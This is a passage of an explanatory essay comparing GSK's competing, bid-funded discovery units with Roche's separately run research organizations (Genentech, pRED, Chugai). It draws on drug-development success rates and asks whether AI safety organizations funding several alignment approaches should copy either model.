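# Competing research units inside drug companies, and whether AI safety organizations should copy them

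## How drug companies organize research, and what can be split

Large drug companies employ hundreds or thousands of scientists to look for new medicines, and organize them in different ways. Some keep research in one organization under one head. Others divide it among research units, groups that each have their own leader and budget and choose their own projects. GSK, the British company that Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham formed by merging in 2000, split its laboratories into units and made them compete for funds. Roche, a Swiss company, owns several research organizations, including Genentech in California and Chugai in Japan, and keeps them separate.

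It is hard to say which arrangement produces more medicines, mainly because a medicine takes so long to develop.

### From target to medicine

A drug project usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity researchers hope to change in order to treat a disease. Genetic or biochemical evidence typically links the target to the disease, as the review *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* explains. The researchers then have to validate the target by showing that interfering with it has a therapeutic effect. Next they look for "hits", molecules that bind to the target, often by running a large collection of compounds through an automated test. Chemists repeatedly modify the best hits so that they bind more tightly, dissolve better, don't affect other proteins and pass through the body without poisoning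 it.

The team tests the improved compounds in cells and animals and usually chooses one as the drug candidate. The company then files for patents and asks regulators for permission to start testing in people, according to the review *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*.

Those tests come in three phases. In Phase I, healthy volunteers take a single dose and later volunteers take rising doses, while researchers check safety and measure how the drug moves through the body. In Phase II, researchers try the drug in patients and normally get the proof of concept, the first evidence that it works as intended in them. In Phase III, they repeat the test in much larger groups. If the results hold up, the company applies for approval to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Chancellor (2024) points out in *Why Are Clinical Development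 Success Rates Falling?* that companies increasingly enroll patients in Phase I too, so that they can drop weak candidates before paying for larger trials.

A drug takes about 14 years on average to go from first idea to launch, including 8 to 10 years from the first human test to approval, according to Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*. That leaves roughly four to six years for everything before human testing. The median time from first human test to approval fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, according to an executive at IQVIA, which runs clinical trials and sells data about them, in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). It rose to 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Finding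 enough patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and idle time between trials adds further delay.

Most drug candidates fail before approval. Chancellor, who works for the data company Citeline, looked at 10,954 development programs from 2014 to 2023. About 47% of programs passed Phase I, 28% of those that entered Phase II passed it, 55% passed Phase III, and regulators approved 92% of the applications that followed. Multiplying these rates gives a program entering Phase I about a 13% chance of passing Phase II and a 6.7% chance of approval.

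Schuhmacher and colleagues found a success rate twice as high. They followed 2,092 active ingredients that 18 leading companies tested between 2006 and 2022, and counted 274 approvals. The average of the companies' success rates was 14.3% (pooling all the ingredients gives 13%). Much of the gap comes from what each analysis counts. Chancellor counts a drug once for every disease in which a company tries it, so a drug that works in one disease and fails in three others adds one success and three failures. Schuhmacher and colleagues would count that drug as one success. They also left out small biotechnology companies, which may take bigger risks.

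At either rate, it is hard to tell a good research unit from a lucky one. Suppose a unit of average quality starts ten programs in Phase I, and each succeeds or fails independently. The chance that none becomes a medicine is about one in five at a success rate of 14.3%, and one in two at 6.7%.

The companies in the study by Schuhmacher and colleagues won 15 drug approvals each over 17 years, or 0.9 a year. If a company with that record divided its research among two dozen units, as GSK did in 2008, each unit could expect one approval about every 27 years. The wait for a drug discovered in-house would be even longer, because large companies got about 65% of their newly approved drugs from outside between 2015 and 2021, mostly from biotechnology firms.

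Managers setting next year's budget cannot wait that long, so they look at earlier signs, such as how many candidates a unit has brought into trials or to proof of concept. These signs are easier to misread, because a unit can put more candidates into Phase I simply by being less selective. Comparisons between disease areas can also mislead. Chancellor finds that 19.1% of blood disease programs that enter Phase I go on to win approval, against 4.5% of respiratory programs, so a respiratory unit could do better science and still produce fewer medicines.

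Artificial intelligence has not made drug development faster so far. A candidate that enters its first human trial today will still take about ten years to reach the market, if it gets there. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that AI-enabled programs at small companies passed Phase I 75% of the time over the latest three years, well above the rate for comparable programs. But they did no better than their peers in Phase II, and industry-wide success rates were unchanged from a year earlier.

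### The older organization by function

Before 2000, large drug companies usually organized research by function. One department did the chemistry for every disease the company worked on, another did the biology, a third ran the clinical trials, and a single head of research and development oversaw them all. A project passed from department to department as it matured.

In *GSK, Organization Structure & Design for Innovation*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Murray (2008) lists the advantages of this structure as economies of scale, clear responsibilities and careers that build on individual expertise. Chemists work among other chemists and learn from them. The drawbacks she lists are that departments can turn into silos, individual managers are removed from profit and loss, and only people at the top can settle questions that involve more than one department.

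Around 2000 the drawbacks got most of the attention. In an undated article, consultants at Bain & Company wrote that the five largest drug companies had quadrupled their research spending over a decade but produced the same number of drugs. They blamed strict boundaries between research, sales and marketing for slow decisions. Bain sells advice on reorganizing companies, so it had an interest in this diagnosis. Tadataka Yamada, who led research at the newly merged GSK, thought that decision-making within research was too centralized and bureaucratic, and that the line between discovery and development was artificial (Mittra, 2016, *Crisis in the Pharmaceutical Industry and the Promise of New Biology*).

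In response, GSK divided its 1,900 discovery scientists among six Centres of Excellence for Drug Discovery (CEDDs), each responsible for one or more disease areas. Greenstreet, who later became GSK's chief strategist for research and development, recalled in *Change Broker* that the CEDDs replaced company-wide biology and chemistry departments.

Rising spending and flat output are a good reason to worry, but they do not show that organizational structure was at fault. Companies may have found the easier drugs first, an explanation that Chancellor offers for the more recent fall in success rates. Murray contrasts GSK with Wyeth, an American competitor that traced its problems to low effort rather than organizational structure. Wyeth kept its functional departments, pressed each one to produce more, and used teams drawn from several departments to coordinate projects.

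Murray also warns that when a company moves away from organizing by function, it can duplicate expertise, fail to spread insights between teams, and slowly lose specialist skills. She suggests that something like this happened at the carmaker Chrysler, which gained a great deal from switching to project teams but later had serious quality problems.

Even companies that split their research seldom split the whole process of developing a drug. GSK's CEDDs took a drug from discovery to proof of concept, then handed it to separate development centers, which ran the large late trials. Schuhmacher and colleagues distinguish companies with a single clinical development unit from those that separate early trials from late ones. They warn that separation can cause fragmentation, misalignment and delay, but add that its effect on success rates still needs study. Debates about competing research units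 are therefore mostly about the first half of the process, when projects cost the least and their prospects are least certain.

### Four choices that people run together

Executives who talk about breaking up research, or making it more like biotechnology, are usually combining several decisions that a company can make separately.

One question is how large a unit should be. Each CEDD had about 300 to 400 scientists, according to Senior in *GSK Tries to Mimic Real-World Biotech*, which is consistent with 1,900 people divided among six CEDDs. In 2008 GSK created smaller units, most of them inside the CEDDs, called Discovery Performance Units, or DPUs (at first also "Drug Performance Units"). Senior puts them at about 50 scientists each, while Chemistry World reported a range from five to 80.

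Companies can also vary how much a unit decides for itself. They might let it choose its own targets, stop its own projects, or buy work from outside contractors, or they might grant only some of these powers. What a company announces may differ from what its scientists experience. Roche describes its units as autonomous, but Oncology Pipeline's *Just how independent is Genentech?* calls the claim thin in Genentech's case, citing the departure of several senior executives since Roche took full control in 2009.

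Companies also choose whether their units compete for money. In a funding contest, units of one organization periodically bid for shares of a common budget. A ring-fenced budget is one the company promises to a unit for a set time, whatever the other units achieve. GSK's CEDDs competed with one another for company funds, and skeptics feared from the beginning that this would cause rifts between them, as Reuters Events' *GSK's CEDD strategy is it working?* recounts. The DPUs had to take three-year business plans to a Discovery Investment Board, a panel of GSK executives and outsiders that included venture capitalists.

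Finally, the fields of two units may or may not overlap. A company does parallel research when it pays two or more teams to work on the same problem at the same time. GSK's CEDDs mostly did not do this. Outsourcing-Pharma's *GSK sets up biopharma research centre* (2003) lists neurology in Harlow, England, psychiatry in Verona, Italy, and heart disease and cancer in Upper Merion, Pennsylvania. The units competed for money but not for the same discovery. So the people who awarded the money had to weigh a psychiatry project against a cancer project, which is harder than seeing which of two teams has solved a shared problem first.

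Overlap also affects spillovers, the benefits that one project's findings bring to another. Two teams working on related biology can learn more from each other than two teams working on unrelated diseases, so they lose more if they stop talking.

Roche combined these choices differently, and its units are far larger than any GSK created. Its two main research organizations are Genentech Research and Early Development (gRED), in South San Francisco, and Roche Pharma Research and Early Development (pRED), in Basel. The new pRED center in Basel houses about 1,800 researchers, and Roche has kept what Citeline's *Roche Opens New Swiss R&D Center* calls twin-track drug discovery with Genentech. Chugai, which joined the group in 2002, has more than 7,500 employees across all roles, according to Roche's *Chugai Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd*.

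| Arrangement | Size | Decides for itself | Competes for money | Field overlaps with another unit's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized department | All the company's researchers (1,900 in discovery at GSK in 2000) | Little; top managers settle questions between functions | Not as a unit; managers choose among projects | No |
| GSK's CEDDs, from 2000 | About 300–400 scientists each | Much, up to proof of concept | Yes, for company funds | Little; one or more disease areas each |
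| GSK's DPUs, from 2008 | About 50 scientists each | Much, within an approved three-year plan | Yes, before investment boards | Little; typically one biological pathway each |
| Roche's gRED, pRED and Chugai | Very large; about 1,800 researchers in pRED's Basel center | Much, by Roche's account; disputed for Genentech | Roche describes no regular contest | Partly; more than one unit may work on a disease |

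The table shows why these companies' records are hard to interpret. GSK's units differ from Roche's in size, funding and how their fields relate, so a difference in output could come from any of these, or from none. Comparing GSK before and after 2008 has the same problem, because GSK shrank its units and changed how it funded them in a single reorganization that year.

Supporters of competition between units think that bidding sends money to the best science. Andrew Witty, who became GSK's chief executive in 2008, told Chemistry World that he wanted a "more ruthless, well-informed and objective approach" to allocating it. Supporters of separate units argue that autonomous groups pursue innovation in different ways, which raises the chance that something succeeds. Roche's *Our teams and structure* briefly makes this argument. Defenders of integration reply that a divided company pays several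 times for the same expertise and that its units fail to share what they learn.

An AI safety organization (a laboratory's safety department, an institute or a government body that does or funds alignment research) faces the same choice when it houses several alignment approaches. Each approach is a research program with its own theory of how to make AI systems behave as intended. The organization has to decide, before anyone knows which programs will work, whether they should bid against one another, hold protected budgets or work as one team.

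## The case for units that compete for funds: GSK

Four executives were the main advocates of competing research units at GSK. Tadataka (Tachi) Yamada headed research after the merger. Jean-Pierre Garnier was chief executive at the time, although Mittra gives Yamada that title. Moncef Slaoui succeeded Yamada in 2006. Patrick Vallance ran drug discovery under Slaoui. He had given up the chair of medicine at University College London to join the company, according to the BMJ's profile *Patrick Vallance* (2015). Andrew Witty became chief executive in 2008 and made the competition much more formal.

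The argument for competing units begins with the individual scientist. On GSK's results call in July 2008, Witty told investors he believed discovery was "an intensely personal small-team event" rather than a process. He said he could sketch for anyone in the audience how a GSK scientist had found the cancer drug Tykerb, but none of them would be able to repeat the discovery.

The executives thought that such a scientist would go unnoticed in a big department. Slaoui told Torsoli, who reported on the reorganization for Bloomberg in November 2011, that talent had been "buried in the ocean". Some researchers had been working on ten projects at once. Zhi Hong, who came from biotechnology to run GSK's infectious disease research, told Senior that the old structure had "lots of places to hide". If the antiviral group had a good year, its results could mask those of a weaker group in the same division.

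In response, GSK made each group small enough that everyone could see who had achieved what, then tied its funding to its achievements. Witty made fun of ordinary budgeting, in which a manager who had 50 last year asks for 52 this year and 55 the next. A unit that has to bid for money must explain what it will do with it. Bidding also helped him answer the question shareholders asked most often, which was how he knew that GSK was spending its $6 billion research and development budget properly. He also wanted drug research to compete for money with the rest of the company, so that the next pound went to a laboratory only if it would earn more there than in vaccine manufacturing or consumer products.

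This argument has two parts, and a company can accept one without the other. A small team may feel that it owns its project even if its budget is safe. Pfizer tried something close to this at about the same time, dividing its research on biological drugs among small autonomous units, each with its own chief scientist, but without funding cycles or investment boards. Corey Goodman, who ran the units, told Senior that he preferred carrots to sticks, although a unit's record would still affect its later funding. GSK wanted small teams that also competed with each other, and it took two attempts to set them up.

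### Six centers in place of one department

GSK presented the CEDDs to investors in February 2001. In *Strategy for Growth Unveiled* (2001), Yamada described them as small business units within a larger research organization, each meant to be autonomous, accountable and entrepreneurial, like a biotechnology company.

The 1,900 discovery scientists went into six centers. PharmaTimes' *Drug Performance Units are an evolutionary step, says GSK* (2008) lists their fields:

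- heart disease and urogenital disease
- metabolic and viral disease
- microbial disease, musculoskeletal disease and cancer
- neurological and gastrointestinal disease
- psychiatric disease
- respiratory and inflammatory disease

Three of the centers were in the United States, two in Britain and one in Italy, according to a business school case by Bátiz-Lazo (2005), *GSK*. Together they organized the work of 24 research sites that the two merging companies had owned.

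A CEDD controlled the middle of drug development. It could take a promising compound from GSK's own early research or license one from a university or another company. Its scientists then improved the compound, tested it and ran the human trials up to proof of concept. According to GSK's annual filing for 2007, each CEDD was also responsible for identifying the most relevant targets in its disease area, so by then the centers had a say in where projects began.

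GSK still ran the stages before and after the centers' work centrally. It kept gene sequencing, automated chemistry and the screening of large compound collections in company-wide divisions because, as Bátiz-Lazo explains, the skills were scarce, the equipment was expensive, and both were useful for many diseases. It also centralized the large late trials and marketing, which have to satisfy regulators in many countries at once. A small unit would gain little from doing them its own way. Roughly one in eight of GSK's research and development staff, who numbered about 15,000 at the time, worked in the new centers.

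The CEDDs bid for head office's money, and Bátiz-Lazo mentions that they might one day also raise funds from venture capitalists or the stock market. To attract ambitious scientists, GSK planned to offer them large share options and royalties on medicines they had helped invent, as biotechnology firms did. David Crawley, an analyst quoted by Reuters Events in 2003, thought the structure let GSK move resources more flexibly and tied laboratory work more closely to early trials. Others doubted from the start that head office would allow the CEDDs as much freedom as it had promised.

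The competition was probably fairly mild. When Witty joked about managers asking for 52 after getting 50, he was describing how GSK's own discovery groups had obtained money before 2008, which suggests that much of it was still allocated by annual request. The three-year bids and outside investors came later.

Meanwhile the centers grew in number and size. GSK added a seventh center, for biopharmaceuticals, in 2003. According to its filing for 2007, it had 11, including one in Zagreb that it had acquired with the research institute of the Croatian company Pliva. In 2008 it reorganized them around eight disease areas, and PharmaTimes reported that each had 400 to 600 scientists, well above the number in the original centers.

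José Carlos Gutierrez-Ramos, an immunologist who joined GSK in 2007 to run its immuno-inflammation CEDD, told Senior that the centers were too big and lacked a biotechnology company's appetite for risk and sense of ownership. Yamada had said much the same about the single department that the CEDDs replaced. Witty told investors that the CEDDs had worked, and a spokesperson called the next step an evolution. Senior concluded, however, that the CEDDs had not solved the productivity problem.

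### The unit without laboratories

In 2005 GSK set up the Centre of Excellence for External Drug Discovery (CEEDD), a research unit led by Maxine Gowen that did almost no research of its own. It had its own budget and portfolio like any other CEDD but depended on outside science, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *GSK's CEEDDs*. About 20 GSK scientists worked there. Their job was to find biotechnology companies and academic groups with good projects and bring the resulting drugs to proof of concept.

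They usually did this by buying an option. GSK paid a biotechnology company some money early on, and the company continued its research much as before. When the drug reached proof of concept, GSK could license it for a much larger sum and take over the late trials. If GSK declined, the company could sell the drug to someone else. Exelixis, a Californian firm, licensed one compound to Bristol-Myers Squibb on good terms after GSK declined it.

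The CEEDD had no laboratories of its own, so it had no in-house projects to protect. Scientists tend to undervalue ideas from elsewhere, a habit the industry calls "not invented here" syndrome, and a manager choosing between an outsider's project and a colleague's may well favor the colleague's. The CEEDD also gave GSK's internal units a new kind of competitor, because head office could move money to outside partners if they delivered drugs at lower cost. By 2008, Witty expected that up to half of GSK's discovery work might eventually come from outside.

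The unit's success at making deals made it less necessary. By early 2009 the immuno-inflammation and infectious disease CEDDs were making their own option deals. Dynavax, for example, received $10 million from Gutierrez-Ramos's center in December 2008 for options on drugs against autoimmune and inflammatory diseases, with up to $200 million more per program if the drugs did well. That brought back the conflict of interest, since the same managers now both ran laboratories and picked outside partners. Gutierrez-Ramos dealt with it by counting a successful alliance as the unit head's own success.

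At least one partner was satisfied. David Perry, the chief executive of Anacor, had expected burdensome procedures and resistance to outside ideas, but he told Senior that GSK's scientists helped more than their contract required. He also said it was easy for everyone to feel good about the deal because the programs were going well.

GSK closed the CEEDD in 2012, after 16 alliances, according to BioCentury's *Uprooting CEEDD*. GSK said that its other scientists had learned to make such deals themselves and that a separate group had become redundant.

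### How a unit won its money after 2008

The second attempt began in 2008, when GSK carved Discovery Performance Units out of the CEDDs. Early press reports put the number at about two dozen, but GSK's *Annual summary 2008* gives 35. GSK ran the system, with adjustments, until it changed its approach in 2018.

A unit started with a field narrow enough for a small team. Gutierrez-Ramos listed ten areas of immunology that he wanted GSK to be in. He judged the science in four of them young enough for GSK to catch up or lead, and he gave each of those to a DPU. He looked for partners in the other six. One of the DPUs worked on regulatory T-cells, which restrain the immune system, and another on enzymes that switch genes on and off. Hong split his antiviral group into two units, one for HIV and one for hepatitis C. At first senior managers made these choices. In 2011 GSK posted a message on its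 internal network inviting anyone with an idea for a new unit to propose it, and received more than 50 responses it thought worth considering.

The unit's leaders then wrote a three-year business plan, which had to explain what the unit would focus on and why the result would be valuable to GSK. The company told PharmaTimes it would judge plans by ambition and willingness to take risks, as well as by measures of performance. Gutierrez-Ramos considered the money equivalent to a young company's first two rounds of investment, and said GSK's managers had a good idea of what 40 or 50 people could do with it in two or three years.

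The Discovery Investment Board came next. Its outside members included venture capitalists, chief executives of biotechnology companies, and people who had worked for organizations that pay for medicines. Witty invited them for their objectivity and assured investors that they did not soften their criticism. GSK also set up lower-level boards. The immuno-inflammation board had two venture capitalists and two outside chief executives, and it decided what each unit had to deliver. Hong chaired the infectious diseases board, so the units there answered to a panel led by their own boss.

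The units competed for $1 billion a year, about a sixth of what GSK spent on research and development. Divided among 35 units, that comes to about $29 million each per year, or $86 million over three years, which was a lot of money for a team of 50. Most of the rest of the budget was not allocated through this competition, but GSK did bring outsiders into other decisions. Panels of independent scientists assessed the research. Before GSK began Phase III trials of a drug, officials from bodies that pay for medicines advised on whether they would buy it.

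A successful bid won three years of funding, but the board tied the money to milestones and could revise its decision during the cycle. The funding was therefore less secure than a ring-fenced budget but more secure than an annual allocation.

The unit could spend its funding largely as it chose. It could use GSK's laboratories without paying for rent or electricity, or buy the work from contractors. Gutierrez-Ramos said his units could go to India if they liked. In principle this put pressure on GSK's central departments too, because a unit that found them slow could use contractors instead. Vallance told Life Science Leader that the central platforms existed to support the projects "and not the other way around".

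Scientists could earn far more than before if their programs succeeded. GSK could not match the shares offered by biotechnology companies, which may multiply in value, so Gutierrez-Ramos promised cash bonuses when programs passed certain milestones. Senior reports that the bonus could exceed a year's salary by the end of a three-year cycle. Witty also planned to reward scientists when health systems agreed to pay for a drug, which happens years after a discovery team has finished its work.

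A team that earns bonuses when its drug reaches milestones has less reason to stop work on a doubtful one. GSK knew of this criticism, and told PharmaTimes that it would reward ambitious risk-taking and also hold teams accountable for failure and poor decisions. Doing both is hard because most ambitious drug projects fail even when the decisions behind them are sensible. Vallance said in 2011 that GSK was developing fewer experimental treatments of its own than before, though the company declined to give the numbers. He took the drop as a sign that units were making hard decisions earlier.

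After three years, the unit had to go before the panel again, whether or not it had brought a drug to proof of concept.

### The first review

The first full review came in two parts in 2011. In June and July, unit heads began defending their work since 2008 before a panel that included Slaoui and Vallance. In a second round of meetings, which started in late October, they asked for money and set targets for the next three years.

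These meetings could be uncomfortable. In BioSpace's *Drugmaker GlaxoSmithKline Creates "Dragon" Culture*, Kevin Lee, who led 60 scientists working on cancer, rheumatoid arthritis and other diseases, described one pitch for three years of funding. Halfway through, none of the executives had asked him a question, and he began to wonder what he had done wrong.

Edith Hessel, whose unit studied severe respiratory inflammation, took care to convince the board that her team was not "on a fishing expedition", according to The Pink Sheet's *GSK Offers a Window Into Attempts at Biotech-like R&D*. Her team started by sorting patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) into groups so that later trials could test a drug more efficiently, whereas researchers normally start by choosing a target from a theory about how a disease works. The team also replaced animal experiments with faster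 laboratory screens. The board gave her three more years.

Robin Carr, a unit head who worked on lung damage, told Torsoli that the review involved a lot of debate about his targets, but that Slaoui, Vallance and the others already knew much of what he had to report. They had been monitoring the unit and commenting on its work for three years. A venture capitalist who hears a pitch from a stranger knows much less and is free to turn it down, whereas GSK's panel was reviewing colleagues in a system that two of its members had helped to design.

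Vallance presented the results at a seminar in early 2012, according to The Pink Sheet. GSK closed three units, created four and split one in two, which took the total from 38 to 40. Funding rose by more than 20% for six units and fell by more than 20% for five.

| Outcome of the 2011 review | Units | Share of the original 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 3 | 8% |
| Cut by more than 20% | 5 | 13% |
| Raised by more than 20% | 6 | 16% |
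| Split in two | 1 | 3% |
| Continued with a smaller change or none | 23 | 61% |

(The last row assumes that no unit belongs in two of the others.)

The review was a renewal for most units, with about four in five avoiding both closure and a large cut. In Vivo's *How GSK Is Driving Early Stage Research In Its DPUs* also reported that most had survived. BioWorld quoted Witty as saying after the review that GSK would "consistently prune and focus", and "prune" fairly describes what the board did.

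The review moved more money than the number of closures might suggest. GSK's total discovery budget did not change that year, so anything one unit gained had to come from elsewhere in the budget. If the 38 units had all had equal budgets, closing three would have freed 7.9% of the money, and cutting five by 20% would have freed another 2.6%. On that assumption, the review redistributed at least a tenth of the total, or more than $100 million a year if the total was still about $1 billion. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the units varied in size and GSK did not report changes below 20%. Still, a tenth is much more than managers move when each asks for a few percent above last year's budget.

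GSK had also been closing units before the review. Between 2008 and 2011 it created eight, closed six and changed the focus of four. These changes appear to be separate from the review, since adding eight to the original 35 and subtracting six gives 37, close to the 38 that entered it. If so, GSK closed twice as many units before the review as during it. The weakest teams may never have reached the panel, which would help explain why the panel closed so few.

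But GSK also had reasons other than poor performance to close a unit. Slaoui told the seminar that the company had left some fields altogether, including gastrointestinal disease, hypertension, pain, depression and anxiety, because it found them scientifically difficult or commercially unattractive. Even an excellent team working on depression would have had no future there. Companies without funding contests make such decisions too. In 2008, GSK's management had reviewed its CEDDs and cut them from 11 to eight, a larger proportional change than any the DPU contest produced. Some of the turnover among the DPUs would presumably have happened without any bidding.

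GSK's scientists had more to fear from general cost-cutting than from the board. BioWorld reports that the company's research and development staff fell 30%, from 15,000 to 10,500, as it introduced the new units. Three closed units of average size would have employed about 150 people. Christoph Westphal, who ran the CEEDD in 2009, expected GSK to shut a failing unit without necessarily firing anyone, which he called "punishment for an idea, not an individual". The units also could not go bankrupt, as a real biotechnology company can.

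So few units lost all their funding, but the contest still moved a moderate amount of money. It may have affected behavior more than either measure suggests, since people may work differently under a threat even if it is seldom carried out. The board may have renewed most of the units because they were good. It may also have renewed them for lack of evidence against them, if three years was too short to judge their work, as critics outside GSK argued at the time.

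### Roberto Solari's unit

Roberto Solari, a biologist, left Glaxo in 1999 because he thought its industrialized approach to research stifled creativity. He came back in 2007 after his friend Carr persuaded him. The CEDDs appealed to him as an attempt to give scientists more power. "If I thought I was coming back to a sausage factory, I wouldn't have," he told Torsoli in May 2011.

When GSK created the DPUs, three years before the review, Solari's staff fell from 120 people to 35. The cut was part of the reorganization and fit GSK's aims; he had not lost a contest. Dave Allen, who oversaw six of the units, explained that in the old company a senior manager was someone who controlled a lot of people. Solari had been steeply demoted by that standard, but under the new one he had gained a team that could concentrate on a single problem. His unit studied allergic inflammation and was looking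 for drugs that would change the course of asthma instead of only relieving its symptoms.

In October 2011, as the second round of the review was starting, Solari lost his position as head of the unit. GSK confirmed that he still worked for the company, but neither he nor its spokeswoman would discuss the reasons for the change. Fierce Biotech's *GSK shakes up R&D units during high-profile review* treated his removal as a result of the review. The timing makes that plausible, but GSK had also replaced some unit heads before the review began. Vallance said GSK had moved "one or two" because they "didn't quite meet expectations". He did not name them, but said one was doing brilliantly in another job and might lead a unit again.

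GSK said that the unit's research would continue. This was the reverse of what Westphal had predicted, since the idea survived and the individual bore the consequences. That may be the more natural outcome in a large company. When a biotechnology firm runs out of money, its project ends and its leader loses the job, whereas GSK could decide that the science was promising and give it to someone else. Slaoui had said that scientists now "live or die with their project", but that bargain is weaker for a unit head if the project can survive and be finished by others, as Solari's was to be.

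The people who had worked for him mostly liked the new system. Vikki Barrett, a senior scientist who coordinated deliveries of donated human lungs for three units, said she used to have six things coming at her and could now concentrate on one. Malcolm Begg, another member of the team, better understood why he was doing his experiments and was glad to know everybody by name. OINDP News' *Bloomberg highlights changes in GSK respiratory drug research* (2011) reported that the respiratory researchers in Torsoli's article were all positive. But they were employees speaking on the record about their employer, so their approval should be discounted a little.

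The scientists praised having fewer projects and fewer colleagues. GSK could have given them both without making anyone bid for money. At about the same time, GSK also brought together scientists who had been working at separate sites, and Witty credited that with producing more chance insights. None of this is evidence against competition, but the scientists' satisfaction is better evidence for small, focused teams than for rivalry between them.

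Alison Ford, who led biology in Solari's former unit, said she and her colleagues had been apprehensive about the review. The team owned its work more than before, she said, so its members worried more about what would happen to it.

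## The case for separate units under one owner: Roche, Genentech and Chugai

Every discovery unit at GSK ultimately answered to one head of research, who also sat on the panel that decided the units' funding. Severin Schwan, who ran Roche from 2008 to 2023 and now chairs its board, thought a drug company was better off without such a person. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Organizing for breakthrough innovation*, he argued that any global head of research and development is inevitably biased toward some approaches and will want to impose central guidelines and committees. So Roche had none, and the heads of its drug research units reported directly to Schwan.

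His reasoning starts from the observation that important medicines often begin as ideas few scientists believe in. By his account, Genentech was searching for new antibodies when most scientists doubted that drugs like Herceptin and Avastin could treat cancer. A research head who shared that doubt might have stopped the work. If a company has two research heads who think differently, an idea that one would stop may survive under the other.

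Suppose a research head turns down good but unfashionable ideas half the time. A company with one head loses half of these ideas, but a company with two loses only a quarter if the heads judge independently and scientists can take an idea to both. If the heads judge by the same rules, they will tend to reject the same ideas, and the second will add little except cost. Two heads will also let more bad ideas through. Schwan accepted some waste, saying, "I'd rather have 10 percent more innovation than 10 percent more efficiency."

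He applied the argument only to early research, where he thought insight mattered and scale didn't. He wanted one global organization, with no duplication, for large trials because they need many patients and cost a lot.

Schwan also disagreed with much of what GSK was doing. He said that big companies that imitate start-ups risk giving up their money and expertise for little gain, and that handing scientists a few shares in a large listed company produces "the worst of both worlds". He called attempts to measure the expected return on research absurd, whereas GSK's three-year plans and milestone bonuses depended on someone being able to judge early research in advance.

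In 2018, analysts at the brokerage Bernstein asked Schwan about merging Genentech's research with Roche's own, and he said it would happen "over my dead body", according to Fierce Biotech's *Consolidate pRED and gRED R&D units?* The analysts reported that he thought the two units would lose much of their culture and diversity of thinking under one leadership. He also told them that Roche owed its pipeline to the separation. But he had been in charge for the whole period and was defending his own design, and nobody can know what a merged organization would have discovered.

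### What Roche promised Genentech

Roche bought just over half of Genentech in 1990 but let it operate as a separate company. In July 2008 it offered to buy the rest, and in March 2009 the two sides agreed on $95 a share, or about $46.8 billion in total.

In its first offer, Roche (2008) announced that Genentech's research center would remain an independent unit to safeguard "a diversity of different approaches". CHEManager's *After Roche Merger, Biotech Tail Wags Big Pharma Dog* (2012) instead calls autonomy a concession to Genentech, which feared that a merger would damage innovation and drive away its best scientists and managers.

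Both explanations are probably right. Much of what Roche was buying was a group of people who could resign. According to Genentech's *Not Business as Usual*, the company's chief executive, Arthur Levinson, assured them that he believed Roche's leaders were sincere. Genentech also kept its name and its own chief executive and board. But the explanations differ on how long the promise should last. A concession made to retain scientists becomes less necessary as they retire or move on, while a policy based on Schwan's beliefs depends on whether his successors share them.

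Roche merged most of the rest of the business, starting with the plans that Roche (2009) published with the agreement.

| Function | Arrangement after the purchase |
|---|---|
| Research and early development | Separate, as gRED in South San Francisco and pRED under Roche |
| Late-stage development | One global organization |
| Manufacturing | One global organization; closure of Roche's plant in Nutley, New Jersey |
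| US commercial business | Run from South San Francisco under Genentech's name, with both sales forces kept |
| Informatics and finance | Consolidated with Genentech's |
| Partnering with outside companies | Separate until 2018, then one global team, now about 140 people |

Roche expected the combination to save $750 million to $850 million a year before tax, mostly from late-stage development, manufacturing, administration and support. It did not list early research as a source of savings. Some of the integration favored Genentech. Roche moved its American headquarters to Genentech's site, and by 2012 its chief medical officer was Hal Barron, who came from Genentech.

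The 2018 change affected work closer to research, because the partnering team looks for outside drugs and technologies that a research unit might want. Genentech describes the shared team on its website and says in the same paragraph that gRED remains independent.

### How money and drug candidates move

Schwan described Roche's budget process in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, condensed in MIT Sloan Alumni's *DILS* (2013). Roche was spending about $10 billion a year on research and development. Schwan capped the group's total and let the units decide how to use their money. If a scientist brought him a good idea, he would find the money for it.

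He told McKinsey Quarterly much the same, adding that good scientists always ask for three times as much money as the company has, so someone at the top still has to divide it. He tried not to steer the money toward particular diseases. Roche had found only by chance that its cancer drug MabThera also worked in rheumatoid arthritis, and he worried that a company that focused on cancer might miss the next major advance elsewhere. But he made exceptions. When many companies were investing in drugs that turn the immune system against cancer, Roche's leaders discussed whether to shift money to them from other work.

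A unit controls its drug candidates through the early trials. To take a candidate further, it applies to a late-stage portfolio committee, which takes technical advice from subcommittees. Either the head of global development or the head of product strategy then makes the final decision. The unit's authority ends about where a CEDD's did at GSK.

The public record does not show a contest for research funds between gRED and pRED. Joel Claret, the McKinsey partner who interviewed Schwan, asked him whether the units sometimes worked on the same things or competed for resources. Schwan said he didn't mind some overlap but didn't answer the part about resources. He mentioned no bids, outside panel, or date on which a unit had to justify its existence. He didn't describe a ring-fenced budget either, since the chief executive can change the amount and hasn't promised it for a set time.

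The units do compete loosely, because late trials are expensive and a drug from Basel may take a place that one from South San Francisco could have had. But by then the committee is choosing between drugs and has evidence from patients, whereas GSK's investment boards had to choose between teams, often with little more than the teams' plans as evidence.

### Two very unequal records

Three years after the purchase, Genentech looked like the much better research organization. Roche's four best-selling medicines in 2011, Rituxan, Avastin, Herceptin and Lucentis, all came from Genentech's laboratories and brought in 55% of the group's drug sales, according to CHEManager. Five of the seven drugs that Bernstein considered the most promising in Roche's pipeline were also Genentech's.

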